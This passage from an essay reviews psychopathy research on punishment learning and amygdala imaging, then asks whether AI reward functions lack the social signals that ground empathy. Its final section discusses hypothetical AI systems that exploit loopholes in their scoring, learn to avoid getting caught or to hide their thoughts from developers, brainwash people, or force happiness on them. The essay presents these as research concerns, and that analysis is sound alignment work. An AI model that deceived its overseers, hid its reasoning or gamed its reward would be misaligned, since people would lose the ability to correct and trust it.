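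These results complicate both the low-fear hypothesis and Blair's model, because both predict that someone who is slow to fear a signal will also be slow to give up a punished action. In these rats, the two kinds of learning were almost unrelated. However, nearly all the rats feared the shock, so the experiment can't show how an animal with very little fear would behave. Such an animal might fail to avoid the lever for the reason Lykken gave.

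### Planets and pirates

Unlike rats, people can explain what they think caused a shock. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2021) turned the task into an online game for psychology students. Players clicked on two planets to earn points. After six minutes, each click on one planet had a 20% chance of bringing a pirate ship that took a fifth of the player's points. Clicks on the other planet brought a different ship that did no harm. Sometimes players could spend points on a shield.

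Of the 135 students in the analysis, 43 learned to avoid the dangerous planet and 92 did not. Those 92 made no overall gain once the attacks began, although they clicked as much as the others. They disliked losing points just as much, and valued winning points slightly less. They also knew which ship attacked them, but most hadn't learned which planet brought that ship.

The researchers asked players how likely each planet was to bring each ship, and how likely each ship was to attack. Together, the two answers closely predicted how strongly a player blamed each planet for the attacks. So most players reasoned sensibly from their beliefs, but some were wrong about which planet brought which ship. Players' beliefs about which planet brought which ship were enough to predict whether they were in the sensitive or insensitive group with about 85% accuracy.

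Inattention is a less likely explanation because the researchers had already removed 110 people who failed checks on how carefully they were taking part. It is harder to tell whether a player's mistaken belief led to his clicking or his clicking led to the belief. A player who keeps switching between planets will have more trouble seeing which click brought the ship, especially when the ship takes 1.5 seconds to appear.

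### Telling people what causes the punishment

If players keep choosing the planet that brings attacks because they don't know it is the cause, telling them should help. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments. After three rounds with attacks, the researchers told players which planet brought the pirates and made them pass a quiz about it. Then everyone played another round.

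Of the 404 players, 104 had already learned to avoid the planet from experience. Another 191 avoided it only once they knew. The remaining 109 mostly kept clicking on it. The researchers call this group "compulsive", meaning only that its members continued despite the punishment.

The first experiment also varied the delay between a click and the ship, from zero to three seconds. Shorter delays didn't clearly help, so the wait can't be the main reason players had difficulty. The chance of an attack mattered more. In the second experiment, clicks on the dangerous planet brought the pirates 10%, 20% or 40% of the time, and players were more likely to ignore the explanation when attacks had been rare.

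Players also lost more points when attacks were frequent, so the third experiment kept the average loss equal. With each click, some players had a 10% chance of losing 40% of their points, and others had a 40% chance of losing 10%. The average loss was 4% for both groups, but players who faced frequent, small losses avoided the planet more than those who faced rare, large ones. In the learning formula, both groups would eventually reach about the same V, so V alone doesn't explain why the chance of punishment mattered.

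Players in the compulsive group could pass the quiz, but afterward they still blamed the safe planet more than other players did. They seem to have trusted several minutes of their own experience over what they had just read. Even when they blamed the right planet, this belief affected their clicks less than it did other players'. Mistaken beliefs therefore only partly explain why they carried on.

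### Could this explain psychopathy?

Players in the 2021 study answered questionnaires on impulsivity, anxiety and other traits, none of which distinguished the two groups. The researchers did not measure psychopathy, but it is rare, and about two-thirds of the students failed to avoid the dangerous planet, so most of the insensitive players can't have had it. People who fail to connect an action with its punishment may care about others as much as anyone else does.

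People with psychopathy might still make this mistake more often. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues cite Schmauk's 1970 experiment and the picture experiment by Blair, Morton and colleagues as hints that they do. Newman's card game also fits, because the running record he combined with a pause before each card may have helped men with psychopathy see more clearly that continuing to play was costing them money.

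The explanation works less well for many passive avoidance tasks, in which a number appears alone and the loss follows at once, because there seems to be little else a player could blame. Researchers could check by asking prisoners which numbers lost points and how much they minded losing, then telling them the losing numbers before another round. Men who hadn't made the connection should improve, while those who barely mind losing should keep pressing when those numbers appear.

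Another person's distress is a similar case. When a boy hits a girl and she cries at once, the connection is obvious, so if he keeps hitting, the reason is probably not a failure to detect causes. That failure could matter more when the harm happens out of sight. Someone who spreads a rumor may never see the victim cry, or may see it a week later and not know why. Explaining the connection would help if that person cares about the victim, and parents do something similar when they point out a child's effect on someone else.

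### Punishment learning in the mouse brain

In the rat experiment, the rats might have come to fear the dangerous lever because shocks happened while they were using it. They could then have avoided it without understanding that they caused the shocks. *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning* (Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same Australian laboratory, ruled this out in eight mice. The mice used one lever for five minutes, and every eighth press gave them a shock as well as any food they earned. They then used the other lever for five minutes and received the same number of shocks at the same times, whatever they pressed. They reduced their pressing only on the first lever, so the reduction depended on whether their presses caused the shocks.

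The researchers next looked for traces of this learning across 206 brain regions, comparing eight punished mice with eight others. Thirteen regions differed before statistical correction, where chance alone would produce about ten, and none differed afterward. They then examined which regions tended to be active together, and three seemed especially well connected in the punished mice: the basolateral amygdala, the zona incerta (a small region below the thalamus) and a nucleus in the midbrain. Correlations from eight animals are unreliable, so this was a weak reason to single out these three.

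Stronger evidence came from an experiment in which the researchers used a drug to quiet all three regions during training. These mice didn't develop a clear preference for the safe lever, and they still lacked one two days later, without the drug. They collected food as often as the comparison mice and received a similar number of shocks, so they probably weren't just sleepy or less hungry.

Quieting the basolateral amygdala alone made mice worse at avoiding the dangerous lever during training, but two days later they avoided it about as well as the comparison mice. Quieting the zona incerta had little effect during training but made avoidance worse later. Moul and colleagues propose that the basolateral amygdala is underactive in psychopathy. If people are like these mice, this underactivity could make it harder for people with psychopathy to act on a punishment at the time, but it might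 not stop them from remembering the lesson later.

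## What brain imaging and amygdala damage show

Researchers can use a drug to suppress activity in a mouse's basolateral amygdala and see what the mouse fails to learn. To find out whether the human amygdala works poorly in psychopathy, they depend on brain scans and on the few patients who have lost the amygdala to disease. Individual imaging studies have produced conflicting results. Callous boys had weak amygdala responses to fearful faces, but prisoners with psychopathy in Schultz's study had strong ones to a pattern that signaled a shock. Analyses that combine many studies also conflict, and some critics now doubt that anyone has found a reliable brain abnormality in psychopathy.

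### Two meta-analyses with opposite results

When researchers find a difference between groups in a scanning study, they usually report the coordinates of its peaks, the points where the difference was largest. A meta-analyst can collect the peaks from many studies and check whether they cluster more than chance would predict.

*Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) did this with 25 studies of adults, which reported 460 peaks. Psychopathy was associated with less activity at 254 of them and more at 206. The right amygdala was among the regions that were more active in people with psychopathy. The only reliable decrease was in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which helps people notice events that matter. Many of the increases were in the default mode network, a group of regions that usually become less active when people concentrate on something outside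 themselves.

Two years earlier, Poeppl and colleagues had combined a similar set of studies and found that the right amygdala was less active in psychopathy. Deming and Koenigs replicated none of the earlier findings, and for the amygdala and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex they found the reverse. They attribute the difference partly to method. Poeppl's team counted every peak separately, so a few studies with many peaks could have determined the result. In the later analysis, for example, just two of the 25 studies supplied 182 of the 460 peaks. Deming and Koenigs reduced this risk by counting each comparison once, however many peaks it produced, and giving larger samples more weight.

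Their amygdala result is also uncertain. The cluster extended from the amygdala into the temporal pole and was statistically significant only because of its size, so the amygdala may have contributed little. The tasks ranged from telling lies to looking at pictures of drugs, and few tested responses to danger or distress. When the researchers analyzed social and emotional tasks separately, they still found no decrease in amygdala activity, but there were too few studies for a firm conclusion.

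The meta-analysis also had to exclude 68 studies that examined only regions chosen in advance. Such studies often choose the amygdala, and they account for many of the reports of a weak response. The meta-analysis therefore shows that a weak amygdala response does not appear in whole-brain searches, where effects in a small structure are harder to detect.

A newer analysis of 23 studies, with 534 people with psychopathy and about 590 without, found no place where the peaks reliably clustered. At most two studies overlapped at any one point. The researchers then looked up which regions are normally connected to each study's peaks, and in 20 of the 23 studies these included parts of the same network. The amygdala wasn't one of that network's main hubs. These results suggest that the fault might lie in a network rather than a single region, but some regions connect to so much of the brain that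 they could appear in almost any analysis of this kind.

### Counting the tests that found nothing

A comparison that finds no difference has no peak, so it adds nothing to a meta-analysis of peaks. In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) instead counted every test for the inner surface of the frontal lobes, including null results (those that were not statistically significant). This area includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which in Blair's model uses the amygdala's signals to guide choice. Of the 1,573 tests reported in 101 studies of adults, 85.4% were null.

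| Region | Tests of activity | Null | Tests of structure | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 455 | 89.2% | 98 | 75.5% |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 434 | 83.2% | 89 | 87.6% |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | 433 | 85.0% | 64 | 89.1% |

The positive results were also scattered. Of 22 peaks that researchers had labelled as ventromedial prefrontal cortex, only seven lay at least half inside that region on a standard map. The 2020 anterior cingulate result looks weaker too, because most tests of that region were null once the count included studies of regions chosen in advance.

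The share of null results changes little without the healthy volunteers who filled in questionnaires, whom Blair leaves out of his own evidence and might object to counting here. For activity in the ventromedial region, 88.6% of tests were null in studies that used the PCL-R or a related rating, compared with 90.6% in questionnaire studies.

The task made more of a difference. Among studies in which people viewed emotional faces, 30% found less ventromedial activity in those with higher total psychopathy scores. Among studies in which people had to work out how someone else felt, 37.5% did, compared with 13.3% across all tasks. Blair's model predicts that the differences should be largest when other people's feelings are involved, but each of the two higher percentages represents only about three studies.

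Deming, Mickela Heilicher and Koenigs reviewed brain imaging studies of the amygdala in 2022. Deming's later review cites their work as evidence that the amygdala's link with psychopathy is less consistent than researchers had thought. In the Nautilus article *What We Still Get Wrong About Psychopaths*, the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen cites a 2022 study in which 70.37% of results on the amygdala's structure, such as its size, were null.

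### How null results disappear

Small samples make published effects look larger than they are. Suppose the amygdala response in psychopathy is weaker by 0.3 standard deviations. A study with 20 men in each group can reach significance only if it finds a difference of at least 0.64 standard deviations, more than twice the true one. If journals prefer significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated differences and few of the studies that missed the effect.

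Searching only one chosen region can also mislead. It is reasonable when researchers have a theoretical reason to choose that region beforehand, and it makes a small effect easier to detect. But if a dozen regions respond weakly and researchers examine only the amygdala, the amygdala will seem special. In Berluti and colleagues' analysis, for example, the weak response to fearful faces appeared only when they limited the search to the amygdala.

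Reviewers can then leave out null results that researchers did report. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues measured this in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (2021) by comparing 38 original studies of brain structure in psychopathy with 45 reviews of such research.

| | Results in original studies | Null | Results cited in reviews | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 791 | 64.1% | 1,001 | 9.0% |
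| Amygdala | 13 | 46.2% | 116 | 2.6% |

The original studies contained only 13 results for the amygdala. Six were null, four showed a smaller amygdala, and one showed a larger one. The other two concerned its shape and a more complicated relationship between its size and PCL-R scores. Reviewers mentioned amygdala findings 116 times, but only three mentions were of null results. Someone who read several reviews could easily mistake repeated citations of the same few findings for a large body of evidence.

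Systematic reviews left out null results about as often as reviews that chose studies informally. Part of the gap may come from how Jalava and colleagues counted null results. They recorded one whenever a study's introduction named a region that its results never mentioned. That is usually a sensible guess, but a reviewer can hardly cite a result that nobody reported. The amygdala count is harder to explain this way because they traced its six null results to named studies.

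Larsen, who worked on that comparison, argues more broadly that no reliable evidence links psychopathy, as the PCL-R measures it, to any brain abnormality. The few positive results often point in opposite directions, and he thinks drug use, medication or head injuries might explain them. He blames scientific "spin" for the contrast between these results and popular books, including one in which the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl marvels at how consistent the abnormalities are. Lawyers have presented such scans in American murder cases since 2009, so the exaggeration can affect how courts treat defendants.

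The two opposing meta-analyses already suggest that psychopathy has no agreed brain signature, but Larsen's claim is stronger than that. Even some researchers who scan offenders have become cautious. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* found that amygdala activity hardly differed between groups while people simply watched unpleasant pictures, and the researchers acknowledged that the amygdala problem may be less prominent than first thought. But a lack of reliable evidence for an abnormality isn't strong evidence that there is none, particularly when the studies are this small.

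### What a count of null results can miss

A high share of null results is compatible with a real difference of moderate size. Suppose the amygdala response is half a standard deviation weaker in men with psychopathy than in other men. A study with 20 men in each group would detect this difference only about a third of the time. If 100 teams ran the study, about 66 would report a null result, and a reviewer who counted them might wrongly conclude that the theory had failed.

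Sample size does seem to matter in the frontal lobe studies. In the smallest third of studies, which averaged 22 participants, 93.6% of tests of ventromedial activity were null. In the largest third, which averaged 123, 81.7% were null. We would expect this if larger studies were detecting real differences that smaller ones missed. But when studies tested the region's structure, large ones found null results about as often as small ones.

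If the true difference were half a standard deviation, almost none of the 100 teams would find a significant difference in the opposite direction. For the ventromedial region, Deming and colleagues' tables list 34 significant results linking psychopathy to less activity and 15 linking it to more. Chance alone would produce about 11 of each. This gives some support to Blair's prediction of weak ventromedial activity, but there are too many opposite results for the same difference to be present in every task. Many of the tests also used the same participants, so the 49 results aren't independent. In the dorsomedial region, the results were almost evenly split, with 34 decreases and 31 increases.

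Opposite results could both be correct if psychopathy has more than one cause. Perhaps the amygdala responds weakly in primary psychopathy and strongly in the more anxious secondary kind. A study that combined the two groups would then find an average response close to normal. The 2024 review couldn't test this because it excluded comparisons between anxious and less anxious people with psychopathy. Schultz's small study comparing the two kinds didn't support the idea.

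Activity in different parts of the amygdala could cancel out in the same way. Deming and Koenigs suggest that some of its nuclei may be overactive and others underactive, much as Moul and colleagues propose. If so, the amygdala could still be involved in psychopathy, but this would not support the simpler claim that it responds weakly.

Both reviews covered only adults, so they don't refute the findings in callous children. An adult may have had decades of drugs, injuries and imprisonment, which could hide an early difference or create a new one. But findings in younger people have also "lacked consistency", according to *Psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits in adolescence* (Nelson Aguiar, Vitacco and colleagues, 2023). Ventura's master's thesis, *Comparação estrutural e funcional da amígdala em agressores juvenis* (2022), found only two studies that compared the amygdala in young offenders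 with and without psychopathic traits, and neither reported a difference.

The scans therefore give weak support to the claim that the amygdala underresponds in psychopathy. The best remaining evidence is that the amygdala responds less to fearful faces in callous children, which is a narrower deficit than the general weakness Blair proposed in 2005.

### People without an amygdala

Scans show only that activity in a brain region correlates with a trait. Losing an ability after damage to the region is stronger evidence that the ability depends on it. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues repeatedly showed patients colored slides, some of which were followed by a loud horn. A woman who had lost the amygdala on both sides didn't start sweating at the color that signaled the horn, though she could say which color it was. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, which stores memories of facts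 and events, sweated at the right color but couldn't say which it was.

The woman's results resemble those of the offenders in Birbaumer's study, who knew which face came before the pain but didn't sweat more when they saw it. Marsh (2013), in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, lists seven signs of weak fear that researchers have reported both in psychopathy and after amygdala damage. She considers this overlap perhaps the most compelling evidence that a faulty amygdala causes the lack of fear in psychopathy.

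Her list includes only studies that found a deficit, and it predates several of the experiments that make the evidence on psychopathy look less consistent.

| Sign that Marsh lists | Complication in the evidence on psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Weaker startle during threat | Normal when prisoners had to report the threatening feature |
| Less sweating before a shock | Schultz's prisoners with psychopathy sweated as others did |
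| Weak fear conditioning | Clearer against healthy men than against other prisoners |
| Trouble recognizing fear in faces | Small in adults, and often present for other emotions |
| Trouble recognizing fear in voices | Dawel and colleagues found problems with other emotions too |
| Trouble recognizing fear in posture | Marsh cites one study |
| Less feeling of fear | Much less convincing than the evidence on bodily responses |

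For the last sign, Marsh relies on a study by her own group that asked adolescents to describe recent emotional events. Those with psychopathic traits recalled fewer bodily symptoms of fear than healthy adolescents did, even though judges rated both groups' events as equally frightening. Two said they had never felt fear. These self-reports don't show whether someone felt little fear or didn't want to admit to it.

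Similar symptoms can also have different causes. Weak startle could result from a faulty amygdala or, if Newman is right, from a working amygdala that receives little information about the threat. The parallel therefore shows that an amygdala fault could produce this pattern, but not that it does so in psychopathy.

Marsh has a good reply to Dadds's idea that callous boys misread fear because they look too little at the eyes. She points out that eye gaze can't explain why these boys also have trouble recognizing fear in voices or judging which written statements would frighten someone. She proposes that people recognize fear in others partly by producing a trace of it in themselves. So while Blair's model says the victim's fear fails to teach the boy that hitting is bad, Marsh's says he may hardly understand that fear in the first place, because he feels so little fear himself.

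### Why the damage doesn't make people callous

Marsh notes that adults who lose their amygdala completely don't become unusually aggressive. This seems to conflict with the idea that a poorly working amygdala makes people callous, since losing it should then make them even more so. The best-known patient, called SM in the research, has a rare genetic disease that destroyed her amygdala on both sides. Researchers who exposed her to frightening things reported that she showed curiosity and excitement but almost no caution. They stressed that she still had other emotions, and nobody has described her as a psychopath.

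Marsh's explanation is that most such patients lose the amygdala in late adolescence or adulthood, after years of seeing other people cry. In the learning formula, if a woman learned as a child that hitting is worth −10 and damage later reduced her learning rate to zero, she would keep that value but learn nothing more from a victim's distress.

This works only if the value survives the damage. In Blair's model, the amygdala also produces the bad feeling each time the person thinks of hitting, so removing it should remove both that feeling and the ability to learn it. Blair could reply that by adulthood, other parts of the brain hold much of the lesson as habits, moral beliefs and affection for particular people. That's plausible, but it means the adult conscience depends less on the amygdala than his account of the four-year-old suggests.

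Damage from early life would be a better test, and experimenters have tried this in monkeys. In 2001, a team that included the neuroscientist David Amaral reported on macaques whose amygdala it had damaged when they were about two weeks old. The young monkeys were less afraid of objects such as toy snakes, but more afraid of other monkeys. Early damage didn't produce general fearlessness, though we can't learn much about guilt from monkeys.

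The evidence from early injury is stronger for the frontal lobes. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole, showed little guilt and did not respond to punishment. They also reasoned poorly about moral problems, whereas people injured as adults often still know the right answers even if they behave badly. We would expect this if children need these regions to learn moral values and adults need them mainly to act on those values. But the study had only two patients, and both were more impulsive than the calm, calculating person Blair's model best describes.

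Damage to the ventromedial region in adulthood can make people irresponsible and insensitive, a condition some neurologists have called "acquired sociopathy". But Deming and colleagues note that these patients rarely develop the full set of psychopathic traits.

### Whether the theory depends on the amygdala

Blair's model claims that in psychopathy, other people's distress does too little to make harmful acts unattractive, and that this learning happens in the amygdala. The first claim could be true even if the problem arose in the insula, in the connections between regions, or in a process too widespread for a scanner to locate. Before he built a model around the amygdala, Blair had already proposed that victims' distress makes harmful acts unattractive.

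Lengersdorff's shock task could test, without a scanner, whether people with psychopathy learn poorly from another person's pain. If they learned normally, the theory would fail even if their amygdala responded weakly to fearful faces. The theory could still be right if they learned poorly but had a normal amygdala response, which would suggest that the fault was outside the amygdala.

Without the amygdala, the theory would still lose Blair's explanation of why the same person should be slow to fear a shock, poor at avoiding losses and unmoved by crying. If fear, avoidance and the response to distress don't depend on a shared structure, they needn't fail together, and weak fear conditioning is little evidence of callousness. Researchers would then have to measure learning from distress directly to show that distress is a weak teaching signal. The rats that feared shocks but didn't avoid the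 lever that caused them already suggest that fear and avoidance can fail separately.

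## Whether AI training lacks these signals

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent tries things and a reward function scores the results. Engineers can inspect the reward function to see whether it responds to other people's feelings, whereas psychologists have to infer from sweat, errors and brain scans how much someone learns from another person's distress. If nothing in the reward function responds to other people's feelings, the agent has no direct reason to learn not to hurt them. Some AI researchers conclude that such an agent would behave much like a person with psychopathy. Others expect AI systems to pick up considerate behavior anyway, especially language models, which learn from human writing.

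### Upbringing and inborn signals

The hopeful argument is that engineers could perhaps bring up an AI system much as parents bring up a child, with good examples, praise and correction. A newborn knows nothing about stealing, yet most people grow up unwilling to rob a friend even if they could get away with it, so a learner can acquire kind values from experience.

Psychopathy suggests that a good upbringing may work only on a child who already has the right inborn signals. Two brothers can grow up in the same house with the same rules and scoldings, and one may become callous while the other doesn't, perhaps because other people's crying bothers the callous one less. The twin study that Blair cites supports this view. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, goes further: he thinks differences in parenting have barely noticeable effects on adult behavior, and predicts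 that a psychopath raised entirely on rewards would still be a psychopath.

This prediction goes beyond the evidence. Genes can explain most of the difference between children who all grow up among people, even if none of them would become kind without that experience. Differences in verbal ability are partly genetic too, but a child still has to hear a language to learn it. Callous children's behavior also improved in the Australian trials that coached their parents. Still, the twin study suggests that good examples and praise may not be enough for an AI system that lacks a child's inborn signals.

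Byrnes still finds the human case encouraging. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he reasons that if humans can act in ways that lead to a good future, sufficiently humanlike AI probably can too. But he doesn't regard this as proof, because becoming a kind person may require growing up in a human body, among other people and at human speed, conditions that engineers can't easily reproduce.

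### A reward function with no other people in it

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will be callous unless someone invents a way to prevent it. An AI that could found a company and run it for years couldn't be choosing its actions at random. Byrnes thinks the only realistic explanations for its success are that it imitates skilled people or that it searches for actions that bring about particular outcomes. He calls the second option consequentialism and says that reinforcement learning mainly produces it. Such a search would reject an action that hurts someone only if the harm lowered the score.

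In the toy truck example, the girl's distress lowered the value of hitting her from +6 to −4, so the boy asked politely (+2) instead. An artificial agent that is rewarded only for getting trucks would value hitting at +6. It would hit her even if it learned at a normal rate and understood that she was sad.

Suppose the programmers punish the agent by subtracting 10 points whenever they catch it hitting. This works only if they catch it more than 40% of the time. If they catch it half the time, hitting is worth +1 on average, so the agent asks. If they catch it one time in five, hitting is worth +4 on average, so it hits. The agent therefore gains by making itself harder to catch. Byrnes expects a rule against lying to become a rule against "get[ting] caught lying" in the same way, and Hoffman's objection to smacking was similar.

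Byrnes also cites programmers who worked with reinforcement learning before language models became dominant, and who often found that their systems exploited loopholes in the scoring. This is good evidence that these systems pursue the score rather than what the programmer intended, but weaker evidence about how a system would treat people, because exploiting a loophole in a video game usually hurts nobody. Byrnes does not object to ruthless systems that play chess or design computer chips.

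One commenter on the essay thinks punishment could work better than this. Humans evolved under pressure to seem like good allies, and most of them really do care about their friends. The commenter expects that pretending to care would fail him in the long run, because people are good at reading each other. Developers have even better ways to check an AI system, since they can record everything it does, test it in invented situations and examine its internal workings. The commenter expects similar pressure on AI systems to produce a similar result.

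Byrnes replies that a sufficiently clever agent can be kind when kindness benefits it and stop when it doesn't. He also warns that developers who punish a system for bad thoughts may teach it to hide them. In the truck example, the two sides disagree about whether developers can keep catching the agent more than 40% of the time as it gets better at hiding. Human evolution doesn't settle this, because the people who evolved to detect liars were about as clever as the liars.

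### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that two rewards in the human reward function matter most for kindness. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see a friend suffer. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant when people we like or admire think well of us, and unpleasant when they think badly of us. He also describes reversed versions that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight, and he would leave those out of an AI system.

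Sympathy Reward includes the effect Blair describes, in which a victim's distress acts as a punishment. But Byrnes and Blair place the source of this signal in different parts of the brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the brain's learning system and inborn drives to the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the learning formula, the hypothalamus and brainstem would supply r, and the amygdala would help learn V. The conflicting amygdala scans therefore weaken Byrnes's theory less than Blair's. But Byrnes's theory also has less direct support, because the cell groups he thinks produce the social rewards are hypothetical.

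Both rewards can respond to a thought. In Byrnes's example, the brain treats believing that a spider is nearby as somewhat like seeing one, and produces a real punishment. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people could stop the feeling by closing their eyes. Similarly, someone can feel bad on learning that a friend far away is ill, or ashamed of a lie that nobody has discovered.

Most AI reward functions respond only to what the system does and the results. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them. Approval Reward also responds to what a person imagines others would think. The boy imagines a friend's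 disapproval every time he hits the girl, whether or not anyone catches him, so the 40% threshold no longer matters.

Byrnes thinks both rewards are weak in sociopaths, his word for people with psychopathy. The weak responses to distress in prisoners and callous children give some support to his claim about sympathy. His claim about approval is more doubtful. In an experiment with 110 people, those with more interpersonal psychopathic traits, such as charm and manipulativeness, responded relatively faster for social rewards than for money. The researchers suggested that these people might especially value admiration. Byrnes could reply that some people seek admiration only because it is useful, but reaction times can't show whether that's true.

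### Happiness by force

Byrnes warns that building an agent to dislike human distress, as an engineer who read only Blair might try to do, could create a new danger. For example, an unhappy person may refuse medication and want to be left alone. Sympathy Reward would still favor slipping an antidepressant into her drink, because it counts her happiness but not her refusal. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines a powerful AI strapping everyone to tables and putting them on heroin drips.

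Sympathy can also make people look away. A person who feels bad about a friend's suffering can relieve the feeling by helping, by thinking about something else, or by deciding that the friend is doing fine or is an enemy who deserves it. Dadds thought callous boys missed other people's fear because they looked too little at the eyes, but Byrnes's account suggests that some people might look away because another person's distress affects them too much.

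Byrnes thinks Approval Reward prevents the worst of this in most people. People want to be the kind of person others admire, and others admire those who respect a refusal and stay with a suffering friend. So he would want an AI system to have something like both rewards.

Byrnes isn't sure that would be enough. He says that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A far more powerful AI might find the idea of getting caught absurd, and if it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. On the other hand, people can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, who can't catch or reward them. Byrnes presents this as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist, and he has gone back and forth on it for a long time.

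Engineers would also have to decide whose feelings count. People mostly ignore bacteria, disagree about flies, and sometimes feel sorry for a teddy bear. They feel sympathy in response to cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking, which an AI system wouldn't automatically use. The system might ignore people's feelings, or spend resources caring for objects that have none.

### Whether empathy could come free

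All this may be unnecessary if any good learner develops empathy by itself. Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a brain learns to predict what will feel good or bad to itself, and that these predictions carry over to similar situations. Someone else's burned hand resembles one's own, so it seems bad too. On this account, empathy didn't have to evolve as a special ability for its social benefits, and a reinforcement learning agent might come to dislike other people's pain without anyone adding a penalty for it to the reward function.

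Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, pointing out that people easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta cheese. Under the learning formula, a dislike of other people's injuries that comes only from their resemblance to one's own might soon fade. Suppose a child's own burns make the sight of a burned hand worth −5, but nothing bad happens to him when the hand is someone else's (r = 0). At a learning rate of 0.2, ten such experiences would bring the value of seeing another person's burn to about −0.5. For the dislike to last, he would have to keep receiving a negative signal when other people are in pain.

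The prisoners with high psychopathy scores in Decety's study fit Byrnes's view somewhat better, since their brains responded strongly when they imagined their own pain but less when they imagined someone else's. However, Millidge could reply that something in these men blocks a process that would ordinarily happen by itself. The study shows that empathy can fail, but it doesn't show that evolution had to build a special mechanism for it.

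### What language models take from human text

Byrnes makes an exception for systems that get their abilities from imitating people. Most of the people whose writing a language model learns to predict weren't ruthless sociopaths. They apologized, kept promises and comforted friends, partly because of their social instincts. The model can learn this behavior without having those instincts. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes accepts that language models already show some of the behavior that Approval Reward produces in people.

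Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on these models after the imitation stage, so the disagreement is over how long the human influence lasts. One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggests that even a model that pursues long-term goals might have "human-like goals due to being built from a base of human imitation". Another puts more hope in character training, which trains a model to show a particular personality, and is "moderately optimistic" that it can produce something like a good scientist or entrepreneur, who plans well but has moral principles and is careful around anything dangerous.

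The second commenter admits that long training on difficult goals could break this character, but thinks early and continued character training would more likely than not preserve it. People interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values. An AI system might likewise check each new lesson against its existing character. The commenter is less confident about superintelligence, but thinks the argument may apply there too.

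Byrnes's reply is about systems that keep learning without human help. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks how they could invent whole new sciences. They would need some test to decide which ideas to keep, or their errors would accumulate. He thinks that test would amount to a goal, and that the influence of human writing would fade as more of the models' knowledge came from pursuing that goal.

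A simple calculation shows the conditions under which each side would be right. Suppose human text gives deception a value of −10, and later training rewards successful deception with +5. At a learning rate of 0.2, the value rises above zero after five rewards. If half the training on deception is instead character training that scores it at −10, the average outcome is −2.5, and the value settles near there. Real training changes an enormous number of connected values, so these figures can't predict how an actual model will behave. But they suggest that character training has to continue and to cover the situations in which deception would otherwise be rewarded.

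Byrnes's larger argument also depends on his belief that language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation and can't go far beyond human knowledge while that remains true. As the first commenter points out, this view gets harder to defend as developers do more reinforcement learning. Byrnes says he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained a model without human text, using only reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and got a system that wasn't psychopathic.

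Byrnes is less definite about today's language models. In 2025 he wrote "Beats me" about whether their humanlike behavior would last, because he doesn't expect such models to lead to human-level AI. His argument is therefore strongest for agents that nobody has built yet, and the imitation argument holds up best for the systems that most people use.

A model trained to imitate human writing can also learn to imitate cruelty, because people write about it. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) report that a language model they pushed toward callous traits could still work out what others felt. Many prisoners with psychopathy can also say which acts are wrong. A model that gives a kind answer may therefore have learned to act kindly in general, or only to recognize what a kind person would say.

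### Two requirements based on psychopathy

A December 2022 post on the forum LessWrong tried to turn research on psychopathy into advice for AI developers. It argued that an AI agent should model other people's minds automatically and be able to learn from punishment.

The first requirement comes from Drayton and colleagues' finding that prisoners with high psychopathy scores seemed to take another person's viewpoint less automatically. The post recommends training an AI system to predict how each possible action would affect people, and making those predictions part of every decision so that the system can't skip them. Prediction alone wouldn't protect people, since a con artist can predict his victim's feelings very well. The system would also need something like a social reward, so that upsetting people lowers the value of an action.

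The second requirement comes from Blair's 2004 passive avoidance task. According to the post, the result is well replicated, but De Brito and colleagues did not reproduce it. The post also links the problem to impulsive and antisocial traits, but Blair's later picture experiment suggested a stronger link to Factor 1.

There's also no obvious reason for an artificial agent to have this problem, since it need not have the separate punishment system that Fowles blamed for it in people. In the learning formula, a loss of 10 changes V as much as a gain of 10, but in the opposite direction. An agent that learns this way will ignore a harm if its programmers never gave that harm a negative score. According to the post, its advice about punishment is hard to apply to current methods but is likely to matter more for future systems that pursue many goals over a long period.

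Byrnes, in a comment on the post, objected to describing psychopathy as a failure to learn. If most people like scary movies and one man doesn't, his brain isn't necessarily broken. Similarly, people with psychopathy may find certain things less unpleasant than others do. That would be low sensitivity (ρ) rather than a low learning rate (α). He suggested that the results on perspective-taking might have the same cause. Most people may get into the habit of considering other people's minds because they enjoy it, while those who get little pleasure from it never practice.

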